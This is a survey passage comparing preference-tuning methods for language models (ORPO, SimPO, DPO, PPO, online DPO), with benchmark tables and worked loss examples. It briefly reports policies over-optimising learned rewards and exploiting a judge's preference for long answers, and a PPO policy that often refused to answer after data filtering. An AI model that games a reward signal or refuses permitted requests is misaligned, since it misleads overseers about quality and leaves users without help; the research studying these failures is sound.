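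A response's odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If P is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and their ratio is 2.25. The unweighted penalty is 0.368, and the SFT loss per token is 0.511. With λ at 0.1, a value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the penalty adds only 0.037, so the SFT loss makes up most of the total. ORPO removes everything that DPO removes, plus the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Each batch needs half as many forward passes as in DPO because only one model processes the two responses.

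Mistral 7B trained with ORPO won 11.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 11.0% for Zephyr-β, a DPO model built on the same base. Training on a cleaned version of the dataset raised its score to 12.2%. In controlled tests on HH, a reward model scored ORPO's responses above DPO's 42% of the time at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion. Hong and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters. Their DPO-trained Llama-2 7B produced outputs that they could not evaluate, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

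In Ethayarajh and colleagues' Zephyr experiment, ORPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 39.0% to 36.5%. But they applied it to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, whereas Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to replace that stage.

Simple preference optimization, or SimPO, addresses a mismatch between DPO's implied reward and the text a model generates. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. If training changes these to −58 and −53, the ratios are +2 and −3, as in the worked example. DPO's loss has fallen to 0.474, but the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that DPO often leaves the two responses in the wrong order of likelihood.

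*SimPO* (2024) therefore uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. *MDPO* (2025), which applies the method to mathematical reasoning, gives the loss as

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. If both responses in the example have 50 tokens, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.16 and −1.06. With β at 10 and γ at 0.5, the loss is 1.70, so SimPO still makes a large update on a pair that already partly meets DPO's objective. Dividing by length also prevents a response from gaining or losing reward just because it has more tokens.

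SimPO removes the reference model along with the reward model and critic. Its loss therefore contains no explicit limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, and DPO's derivation from the RLHF objective no longer applies. A test by Ethayarajh and colleagues suggests that the reference model can be useful. When they removed it from KTO, GSM8K accuracy fell from 53.5% to 47.5%, still above DPO's 40.0%.

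The memory saving is also smaller than some descriptions suggest. DPO's reference model is frozen, so its probabilities for a fixed dataset never change, and a developer can compute them once before training and then unload the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the reference model doubles memory use, but *SimPO* acknowledges in a footnote that DPO can be as memory-efficient as SimPO's own method if the program separates these calculations from training. The footnote adds that this is not standard practice.

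## Does reinforcement learning beat reward-free methods when both are tuned?

The 2023 experiments that introduced DPO compared it with PPO baselines that later work suggests were weak. A fair comparison requires the same starting model, the same labels and similar tuning effort for both methods. The studies closest to this standard mostly find that reinforcement learning produces the better model, by a wide margin on programming problems and a narrow one in conversation. Much of the advantage seems to come from training on responses newly generated by the policy being trained, which a DPO-style loss can also use.

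### What PPO gains from three settings

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* why DPO models led many academic benchmarks when, by their account, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They started with an ordinary PPO program with 64 responses per batch and added three changes, one at a time.

Advantage normalisation standardises the advantages within each batch, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward. A larger batch, 512 responses by default, averages each update over more samples. The last change replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights, which slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, without tying it to its starting point.

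They tested each version on dialogue with Llama 2 7B, using a separate reward model as judge, and on programming with Code Llama 34B. The APPS columns show the percentage of problems solved at three levels of difficulty, with up to five programs per problem. For CodeContests, the limit is 1,000.

| Training | Dialogue score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
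| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Baseline PPO cut the share of introductory problems the model could solve by more than half. Normalisation recovered almost all of that loss, and the other two changes took the policy 5.8 points above the SFT model. The same changes made almost no difference in dialogue.

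The difference in rewards probably explains the contrast. A program received 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise, so on hard problems most samples received nothing. If 1% of attempts succeed, a batch of 64 contains no successes 53% of the time, and the update has no correct program to learn from. With 512 attempts, that happens less than 1% of the time. A reward model for dialogue gives every response a different score, so even a small batch contains some useful comparisons.

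These settings can determine whether DPO or PPO scores higher. An iterative version of DPO, which trains on programs the model itself has written, solved 34.2% of the introductory problems. That is nearly twice the score of baseline PPO but ten percentage points below tuned PPO.

Xu and colleagues then compared the finished methods on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them with the public tests and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model and 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier specialised system with 41 billion parameters. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none because it wrote meaningless fragments of code after one pass through the data.

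In dialogue the gap was much smaller. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses to 100 prompts from the HH data in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. PPO won 42% of comparisons against DPO, tied 28% and lost 30%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in five. Human raters gave PPO a slightly larger lead, with 45% wins and 29% losses, though they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of comparisons.

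### How carefully was DPO tuned?

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less thoroughly than PPO. They fixed DPO's learning rate at one millionth and β at 0.1, and searched only over batch size. In a separate test, changing β to 0.05 or 0.2 made little difference on two of the tasks, but they report no search over learning rates, the setting that mattered most for KTO in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments. On the programming tasks, they trained PPO for 16 passes through the problems and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, but trained DPO for only one pass because its performance was already getting worse.

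A score of zero therefore shows that DPO can fail badly at plausible settings, but it is weak evidence of how well DPO could do. The two methods also learned from different data on CodeContests. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO learned from test results on programs its own policy had just written.

DPO was more sensitive than PPO to the model it started from. On APPS, with a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO solved 12.8% of problems when training began from a model already fine-tuned on the task and 0.24% when it began from the pretrained model. PPO solved 15.1% and 13.8%, respectively. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's sensitivity to its tendency to favour responses outside its data. Better settings might have helped DPO, but a method that works from either starting point is easier to use.

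Their safety experiments show how much the choice of data can affect the result. The SafeRLHF dataset has labels for both the helpfulness and the safety of responses. Starting from a general SFT model, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Further supervised fine-tuning on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%.

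The same filtering harmed PPO. With both kinds of pair removed, its reward model learned only to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and the policy often refused to answer. PPO's safety rate was 94.9%, slightly below DPO's, and its helpfulness score was 5.2 points lower. DPO apparently had the better-matched starting model in this comparison. Still, the ranking reversed without any change to either algorithm, so a benchmark that uses one version of a dataset may favour one of them by accident.

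### The same preference data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came closer to tuning both methods equally. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and ran pilot experiments for both methods on two datasets. For DPO they tried three values of β and three learning rates, and for PPO they tried four weights for the KL penalty, several batch arrangements and different training lengths. The best DPO run used a β of 0.01, a tenth of the value Xu and colleagues had used, and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half of theirs. The tasks were different, but this is one more reason to doubt that the earlier DPO runs were well tuned.

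They then trained both methods on five preference datasets, with up to 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, and PPO used prompts from the same dataset. Each score below is the average of 11 benchmarks across six skill categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers' choices between chatbots) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
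| HH (human comparisons) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (model-generated labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings of several qualities) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset where they compared the two, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A developer with a poor dataset would therefore gain more from replacing it than from replacing DPO with PPO.

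Improving the reward model had a surprisingly small effect. Increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its score from 61.0 to 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. But the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly lower than before. Adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts to the training mixture also did not improve the average.

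With Llama 3 8B as the base model and the same settings, DPO averaged 64.1, and PPO averaged 64.9 or 65.8 depending on the size of its reward model. Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better here, but their results show the opposite. But PPO was not reliable. When they switched to the broader set of prompts, its average fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

PPO's advantage may come partly from training on responses from the current policy. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so Ivison and colleagues tried generating 512 at once instead of 64. This cut training from 60 hours to 12, but the later updates in each batch used responses from a slightly outdated policy, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The two versions differed only in how fresh the responses were, yet the drop was half the size of PPO's lead over DPO on the same dataset.

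### The loss or the fresh samples?

PPO and DPO differ in their loss, in their use of a critic and a reward model, and in the responses they learn from. To isolate the effect of the responses, Tang, Guo and colleagues trained policies online and offline with the same loss in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-probability ratios towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a wider gap. The offline version learned from stored pairs. The online version sampled two responses from the current policy at each step, and a learned preference model that takes both responses as input chose the better one.

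Like Gao and colleagues in their study of over-optimisation, Tang and colleagues used a "golden" model in place of human labellers. Theirs was a preference model with 11 billion parameters, while the policy and the learned preference model each had 770 million. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data. They searched over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for the offline method but ran the online method with one fixed set of values, so any difference in tuning favoured offline training.

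The online policies generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks. The lead was largest on summarisation and helpfulness. This is surprising because the online method had no extra source of information about the reward, since its preference model learned from exactly the pairs that the offline method used. In ordinary reinforcement learning, acting in the world reveals new information about the reward.

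Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. To check whether online training wins because it sees a wider range of responses, they saved everything an online run had produced, shuffled it and trained a new policy on it offline. In its original order, this data would reproduce the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled data did little better than training on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses need only come from a policy close to the current one.

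Better responses did not solve the problem either. Response pairs written by the final online policy were much better than the original pairs, but an offline policy trained on them barely improved on the SFT model. Offline training worked best when the SFT model, its starting point, had written at least one response in each pair. This supports Zhao and colleagues' guess about why SLiC-HF trained more smoothly on summaries from its own SFT model.

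An example shows why training on distant responses may improve a policy so little. Suppose the policy gives each response in a stored pair a probability of one in a million. As in the earlier example, DPO then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the other by 3, which cuts the loss by about a third. The preferred response now has a probability of about 7 in a million. By itself, this changes fewer than one in 100,000 of the texts that the policy writes. Any wider improvement depends on the update's side effects on other responses, which share the same network weights. When both responses come from the policy itself, the update acts directly on text that the policy is likely to write again.

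After offline training, the policy's implied reward was higher for the preferred response in 60–70% of the stored pairs. After online training, this was true of only about half the pairs or slightly fewer, yet the policy wrote better responses. A falling DPO loss or rising accuracy on preference pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy writes.

Online training still did better than offline training on most tasks when Tang and colleagues changed the loss to plain supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, though the two did equally well on Chatbot Arena. The gap also persisted with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, but it shrank slowly as the policies grew. All these policies were small by current standards, and the golden model cannot represent everything people value. Within those limits, the freshness of the training data explains more of the result than the choice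 of loss.

Fresh samples help more on some problems than on others. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found it important to sample from the current policy and to use updates that push down bad responses as well as raising good ones. They explain both techniques as ways to make training mode-seeking, meaning the policy can concentrate on a few good responses instead of spreading its probability over everything in the data. According to Ivison and colleagues, these techniques matter most when the best responses are far from what the starting model usually writes. Tang and colleagues add that online training in Tajwar and colleagues' work showed no clear gain when the reward model's highest scores fell within the range of the stored data.

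### Online and iterative DPO

If fresh data is what matters, developers can keep DPO's loss and train on new responses. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model or a set of tests selects a better and a worse one, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO does this in a few large rounds, often using the latest policy as the next reference model, while online DPO does it continually. Both avoid PPO's critic and clipping, but they bring back sampling and usually a reward model, so they lose much of the simplicity that led people to choose DPO.

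In experiments by Xu and colleagues on the HH data, DPO scored 0.611 on the outside reward model after one round of training on stored pairs. Iterative DPO scored 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so training on new responses closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO in 28%, with the rest tied. On SafeRLHF, four rounds raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 99.9%, matching PPO's, but its responses remained much less helpful than PPO's.

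Iterative DPO did not close the gap in programming. On APPS it finished below the SFT model at all three model sizes, even though the tests gave nearly perfect labels. The loss itself may not be to blame, because the set-up gave DPO fewer chances than PPO to learn from its own successes. The base model wrote only five programs per problem. When all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so on the hardest problems the policy again had to learn from text it would rarely have written. PPO kept generating new programs throughout its 16 passes.

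### Judging may be easier than generating

The success of online training is puzzling in theory. A reward model is trained on preference pairs, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do. Sampling responses from the policy and labeling them with the reward model can't add any. Training directly on the pairs should therefore work at least as well as online training.

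Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that reinforcement learning and reward-free methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards, and if training finds the true optimum at each stage. This holds regardless of how many preference pairs there are or how little of the possible text they cover. Any difference in practice must therefore arise because real training fails to meet one of these conditions.

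Swamy and colleagues first checked that the difference between online and offline training exists when almost everything else is equal. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for both versions. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the new pair. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same human labels. They also put considerable effort into tuning offline DPO, which scored well above earlier published results.

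Online DPO still won more comparisons, with GPT-4o as judge and three random seeds. It won after the same number of updates, so extra training does not explain the gap. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO, without any new human labels, so the reward model had evidently learned something from the preference pairs that the policy had not learned from them.

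The results counted against several explanations for the gap between online and offline DPO. Having more samples did not seem to be the reason, because nearly tripling the set of prompts hardly raised the win rate. The penalty for moving away from the reference model could not explain the gap either, because both versions used the same kind. When the SFT model had written all the labelled pairs, online DPO starting from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, as the findings of Tang and colleagues would suggest. But a further round of online DPO starting from the offline DPO policy still helped.

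Swamy and colleagues think the answer depends on how hard a reward model is to learn compared with a policy. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the correct turn at every junction. A reward model may likewise need only a simple rule to judge a summary, while the policy must choose every word of it. If networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained on the same preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

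Some of their measurements fit this account. DPO's implied reward must be a sum over tokens. An ordinary reward model, which has no such constraint, predicted held-out preferences more accurately and was better at choosing the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

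The theory does not fully explain why offline training fell short of online training in Tang and colleagues' experiment. A learned preference model had labeled the shuffled data, so the data already reflected whatever simple rule that model had found. The labels may be good because judging responses is easier than writing them, but training also seems to require such labels on responses close to the policy's own. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others. Their hypothesis also implies that the advantage of online training should shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one.

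### When stored data works better

A policy's own responses are only useful if some of them are worth learning from. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO, using either stored responses or responses newly sampled from the model in each round. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the same preference model labelled both kinds of response. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

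| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Zephyr-7B, SFT version (%) | Phi-2, 2.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored, one round | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh, one round | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from fresh responses as from stored ones in the first round, and two rounds of fresh responses took it to 44.5%. Zephyr gained less than half as much from fresh responses as from stored ones in the first round, but after a round on stored data, it gained four times as much from fresh responses as from more stored ones. No other order took Zephyr above 24%. Phi-2 did better with stored data in both rounds, though its scores were so low that the differences may mean little.

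Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. A model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality examples close to its own best work. This fits the table, and we would expect it because the stored UltraFeedback responses come from many models, including GPT-4, whereas a weak model that compares two of its own poor answers can learn which is less poor but doesn't see a good one.

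Sun and colleagues' finding is compatible with that of Tang and colleagues, whose SFT model had already trained on both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dataset. That model started close to its stored data and could already write similar responses. This was less true of the models Sun and colleagues tested. Their main comparison relies on one benchmark and one preference model, so the point at which a developer should switch to fresh data probably varies between tasks.

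### Which tasks favour which method

Reinforcement learning has its clearest advantage in programming. In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, PPO beat DPO on coding with all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, even though its reward was learned from preferences instead of coming from tests. Xu and colleagues used tests as the reward, and PPO improved only their larger models. It raised the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 44.4% at 34 billion parameters and from 33.7% to 36.4% at 13 billion. PPO has little to reinforce when a model rarely writes a correct program, and at 7 billion parameters it scored 29.4%, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%.

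PPO also did better on reasoning, by 1.3 points on average. This may be because policies trained with PPO were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step. PPO can also use unlabelled prompts, which helped. Using the questions from GSM8K's training set as prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on the test questions from 46% to 62%. This worked only with strong reward models, because weaker ones judged unfamiliar mathematics poorly.

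DPO beat PPO on truthfulness by an average of 2.5 points. It led on four of the five datasets, including by eight points on Nectar. PPO led on UltraFeedback, the best dataset overall, so DPO's advantage may not hold when the data is good. On factual knowledge, the two methods scored about the same, and neither differed much from the SFT model.

PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points is misleading because it comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred the more toxic response. On the other four datasets, PPO and DPO differed by less than a point. Training on the Chatbot Arena data made both policies much less safe than the SFT model, lowering the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. PPO seems to have learned less of the harmful preference.

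For general conversation, the choice between PPO and DPO depends mostly on training time. The two methods were almost level on instruction following overall, though PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. PPO's overall average was 1.2 points higher.

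## Do the same failures return without a reward model?

For conversation, DPO takes much less time to train than reinforcement learning with a reward model, but the quality is slightly lower. The original DPO paper left open whether removing the reward model also prevents over-optimisation. Experiments in 2024 found that over-optimisation and length growth both occur in reward-free training. They also examined a failure in which training makes the policy less likely to write the responses that people preferred.

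### Over-optimisation without a score to watch

Over-optimisation is harder to define for DPO, because no separate score keeps rising while quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted quality against the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. For each size they tried three losses (DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC) and seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts, at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

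With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with a small β, which lets the policy move further, did best after about a quarter of the data, then declined over the rest while the divergence kept increasing. These policies had seen each pair at most once, so repeated passes over the same examples did not cause the decline.

The curves also fit the law that Gao and colleagues found for reward models, with the win rate in place of the gold score. The law had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fit about as well. As with reward models, the evidence that performance rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

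The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to over-optimisation than the 1-billion-parameter policy, which drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once. In RLHF, Gao and colleagues had found that a larger policy made little difference but a larger reward model helped. The two results are consistent because under DPO the policy also serves as the reward model.

Each win rate is based on 256 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about six points, and all the win rates depend on one judge. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single point on the curves. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern when they used DPO and SLiC to train a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on the HH dialogue data.

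Developers often respond by lowering the learning rate. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after people had found the right data and settings, "specifically, surprisingly low learning rates". But Rafailov and colleagues' policies still over-optimised at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same as in the best DPO run in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues did not vary the rate, so a lower one might have delayed the decline.

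Stopping early would help if developers knew when to stop, but they cannot tell from the usual training measurements. Neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implied reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. The KL divergence also grew throughout these runs, so β does not fix it in advance. Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as "static" because β sets it, but that can be true only of the endpoint.

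### Longer and longer answers

Length is the clearest example of a feature that reward-free training exaggerates. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on the HH dialogues and the Reddit summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summaries. Yet the DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made the answers even longer.

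In a run on the dialogues with β at 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first 10% of the first pass through the data. The win rate peaked at the same point, and after that only length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that part of the early gain in win rate came from GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

They then looked for the length bias in the policy's implied reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on responses the policy had written. Gao and colleagues had attributed the decline they saw in RLHF to similar extrapolation. DPO never scores unfamiliar text during training, but training still changes how likely the policy is to write it.

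The remedy starts from the RLHF objective. Park and colleagues subtract α points of reward per token and repeat DPO's derivation, which gives

loss = −log σ(margin + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

where |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred response has 150 tokens to the other's 100. At the start of training the pair already counts as having a margin of 0.5, so its weight in the update is 0.378 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is the shorter one, the weight is 0.622. Training thus learns more from the pairs in which people chose brevity.

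With this term, policies with a small β matched the average length of policies with β at 0.5. Their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. In the longest run on the dialogues, the length-regularised policy finished ahead of ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Controlling length did not prevent over-optimisation, though. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same term to their 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the win rate still rose and then fell, perhaps more sharply than without it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the term works only on a feature the developer has already identified.

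*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes length growth partly to DPO's loss. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so raising each by 0.02 adds 4 to the total for a 200-token response but only 1 for a 50-token one. The paper modifies the loss to reduce the effect of length, and reports outputs 10–40% shorter along with better performance. SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length for a similar reason. Singhal and colleagues also saw length growth with PPO.

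### When the preferred response becomes rarer

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses, so very different policies can have the same loss. With β at 0.1:

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Difference | Loss | Preferred response is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | 5 | 0.474 | 148 times as probable |
| +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 | 7.4 times as probable |
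| −10 | −15 | 5 | 0.474 | 22,000 times less probable |

In the last row, the policy has almost stopped writing the response that people preferred. It has reduced the other response's probability even more, so the loss and the pair's weight in the next update are the same as in the first row. The lost probability has to go to responses that the pair contains no information about.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses or large datasets. To rule these out, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred word, then applied DPO to one pair.

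The preferred word still became less likely in every run. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten prompts, from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. That was mostly harmless, because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" was worse, because the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

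The explanation lies in how a language model chooses words. It stores a vector for each token and compares it with an internal vector that represents the text so far. Razin and colleagues show that, for any token other than the two in the pair, the log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

(token's vector) · (preferred token's vector − rejected token's vector)

plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the vectors have two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1). If training moves the internal vector one step in that direction and leaves the token vectors alone, the score of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 3. "No" has gained on "Never", as the label requires, and "Yes" has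 gained on both. Two similar answers share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other can leave a direction that points away from what they share.

For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity score called CHES, which compares the model's internal vectors when processing the two responses. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Earlier work had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other, but this measure did not identify the harmful pairs.

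### A model trained to refuse that refuses less

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, but both models refused fewer. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the change.

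Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, as with "No" and "Never", and training can shift probability from both refusals to compliant responses. The result also limits the case for fresh data, since the failure occurred even though every response came from the model in training. Sampling from the policy does not guarantee that a pair will contain one refusal and one compliant response.

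Several remedies worked to different degrees. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response to the DPO loss prevented the drop. This term distinguishes the tied cases in the table above because it grows as the preferred response becomes less likely. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again with more data. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses with clearer contrasts also avoided the problem. The filter discards at least 85% of the data, which is acceptable when the goal is a single behaviour but might be too much in general training.

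When Xu and colleagues removed the SafeRLHF pairs in which both responses were safe, DPO's policy became safer, but its helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86, because the model had learned to be helpful from the comparisons between safe responses.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses the same fault by changing the loss. The new loss penalises the policy for giving the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does. The last row of the table would incur this penalty and the first two would not. Razin and colleagues group DPO-Positive with methods that add an SFT term, and they explain why such terms reduce displacement. But their refusal experiment tested an ordinary SFT term, so it supports the general idea more than DPO-Positive's version of it.

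Lambert lists two newer methods that reduce displacement through other simple changes to the loss. Cal-DPO (2024) adjusts the optimisation, and AlphaPO (2025) changes the shape of the implied reward. Lambert adds that the exact effect of displacement in practice is still not well known.

Some displacement is normal. If the reference model has been trained on the preferred responses and now writes similar ones, the average log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities over those responses is roughly the negative of the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy. This average can't be positive, so once the policy changes at all, the preferred responses must on average become less probable. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved during displacement and fell only when it went too far. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction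 following, where many other responses are as good as the preferred one. Displacement is more of a problem for refusals, because the nearest alternative may be the behaviour that training was supposed to remove.

### Responses that no pair mentions

Displacement leaves open where the probability goes, and Xu and colleagues argue that it can go to responses absent from the data. Their example has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset contains one pair, in which people preferred the first response to the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

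log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero, whatever the value of a. A policy with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 therefore minimises the loss, but so does one with 0.1, 0 and 0.9, which produces the unseen response 90% of the time. The RLHF objective rules out the second policy, because the KL penalty is infinite if a policy produces a response that the reference model never generates.

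Xu and colleagues prove that every policy that ideal RLHF training could produce from a set of pairs also minimises the DPO loss on those pairs. Any such policy that exploits an error in the reward model is therefore also a DPO solution. The three-response example completes the theorem by showing that DPO also has solutions that RLHF rules out.

The second half of the theorem requires a policy that gives some response zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, however small. When such a model minimises the DPO loss, it is also the best policy for some reward that fits the preference pairs equally well, namely its own implied reward, and the two sets of solutions are the same. This agrees with the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved.

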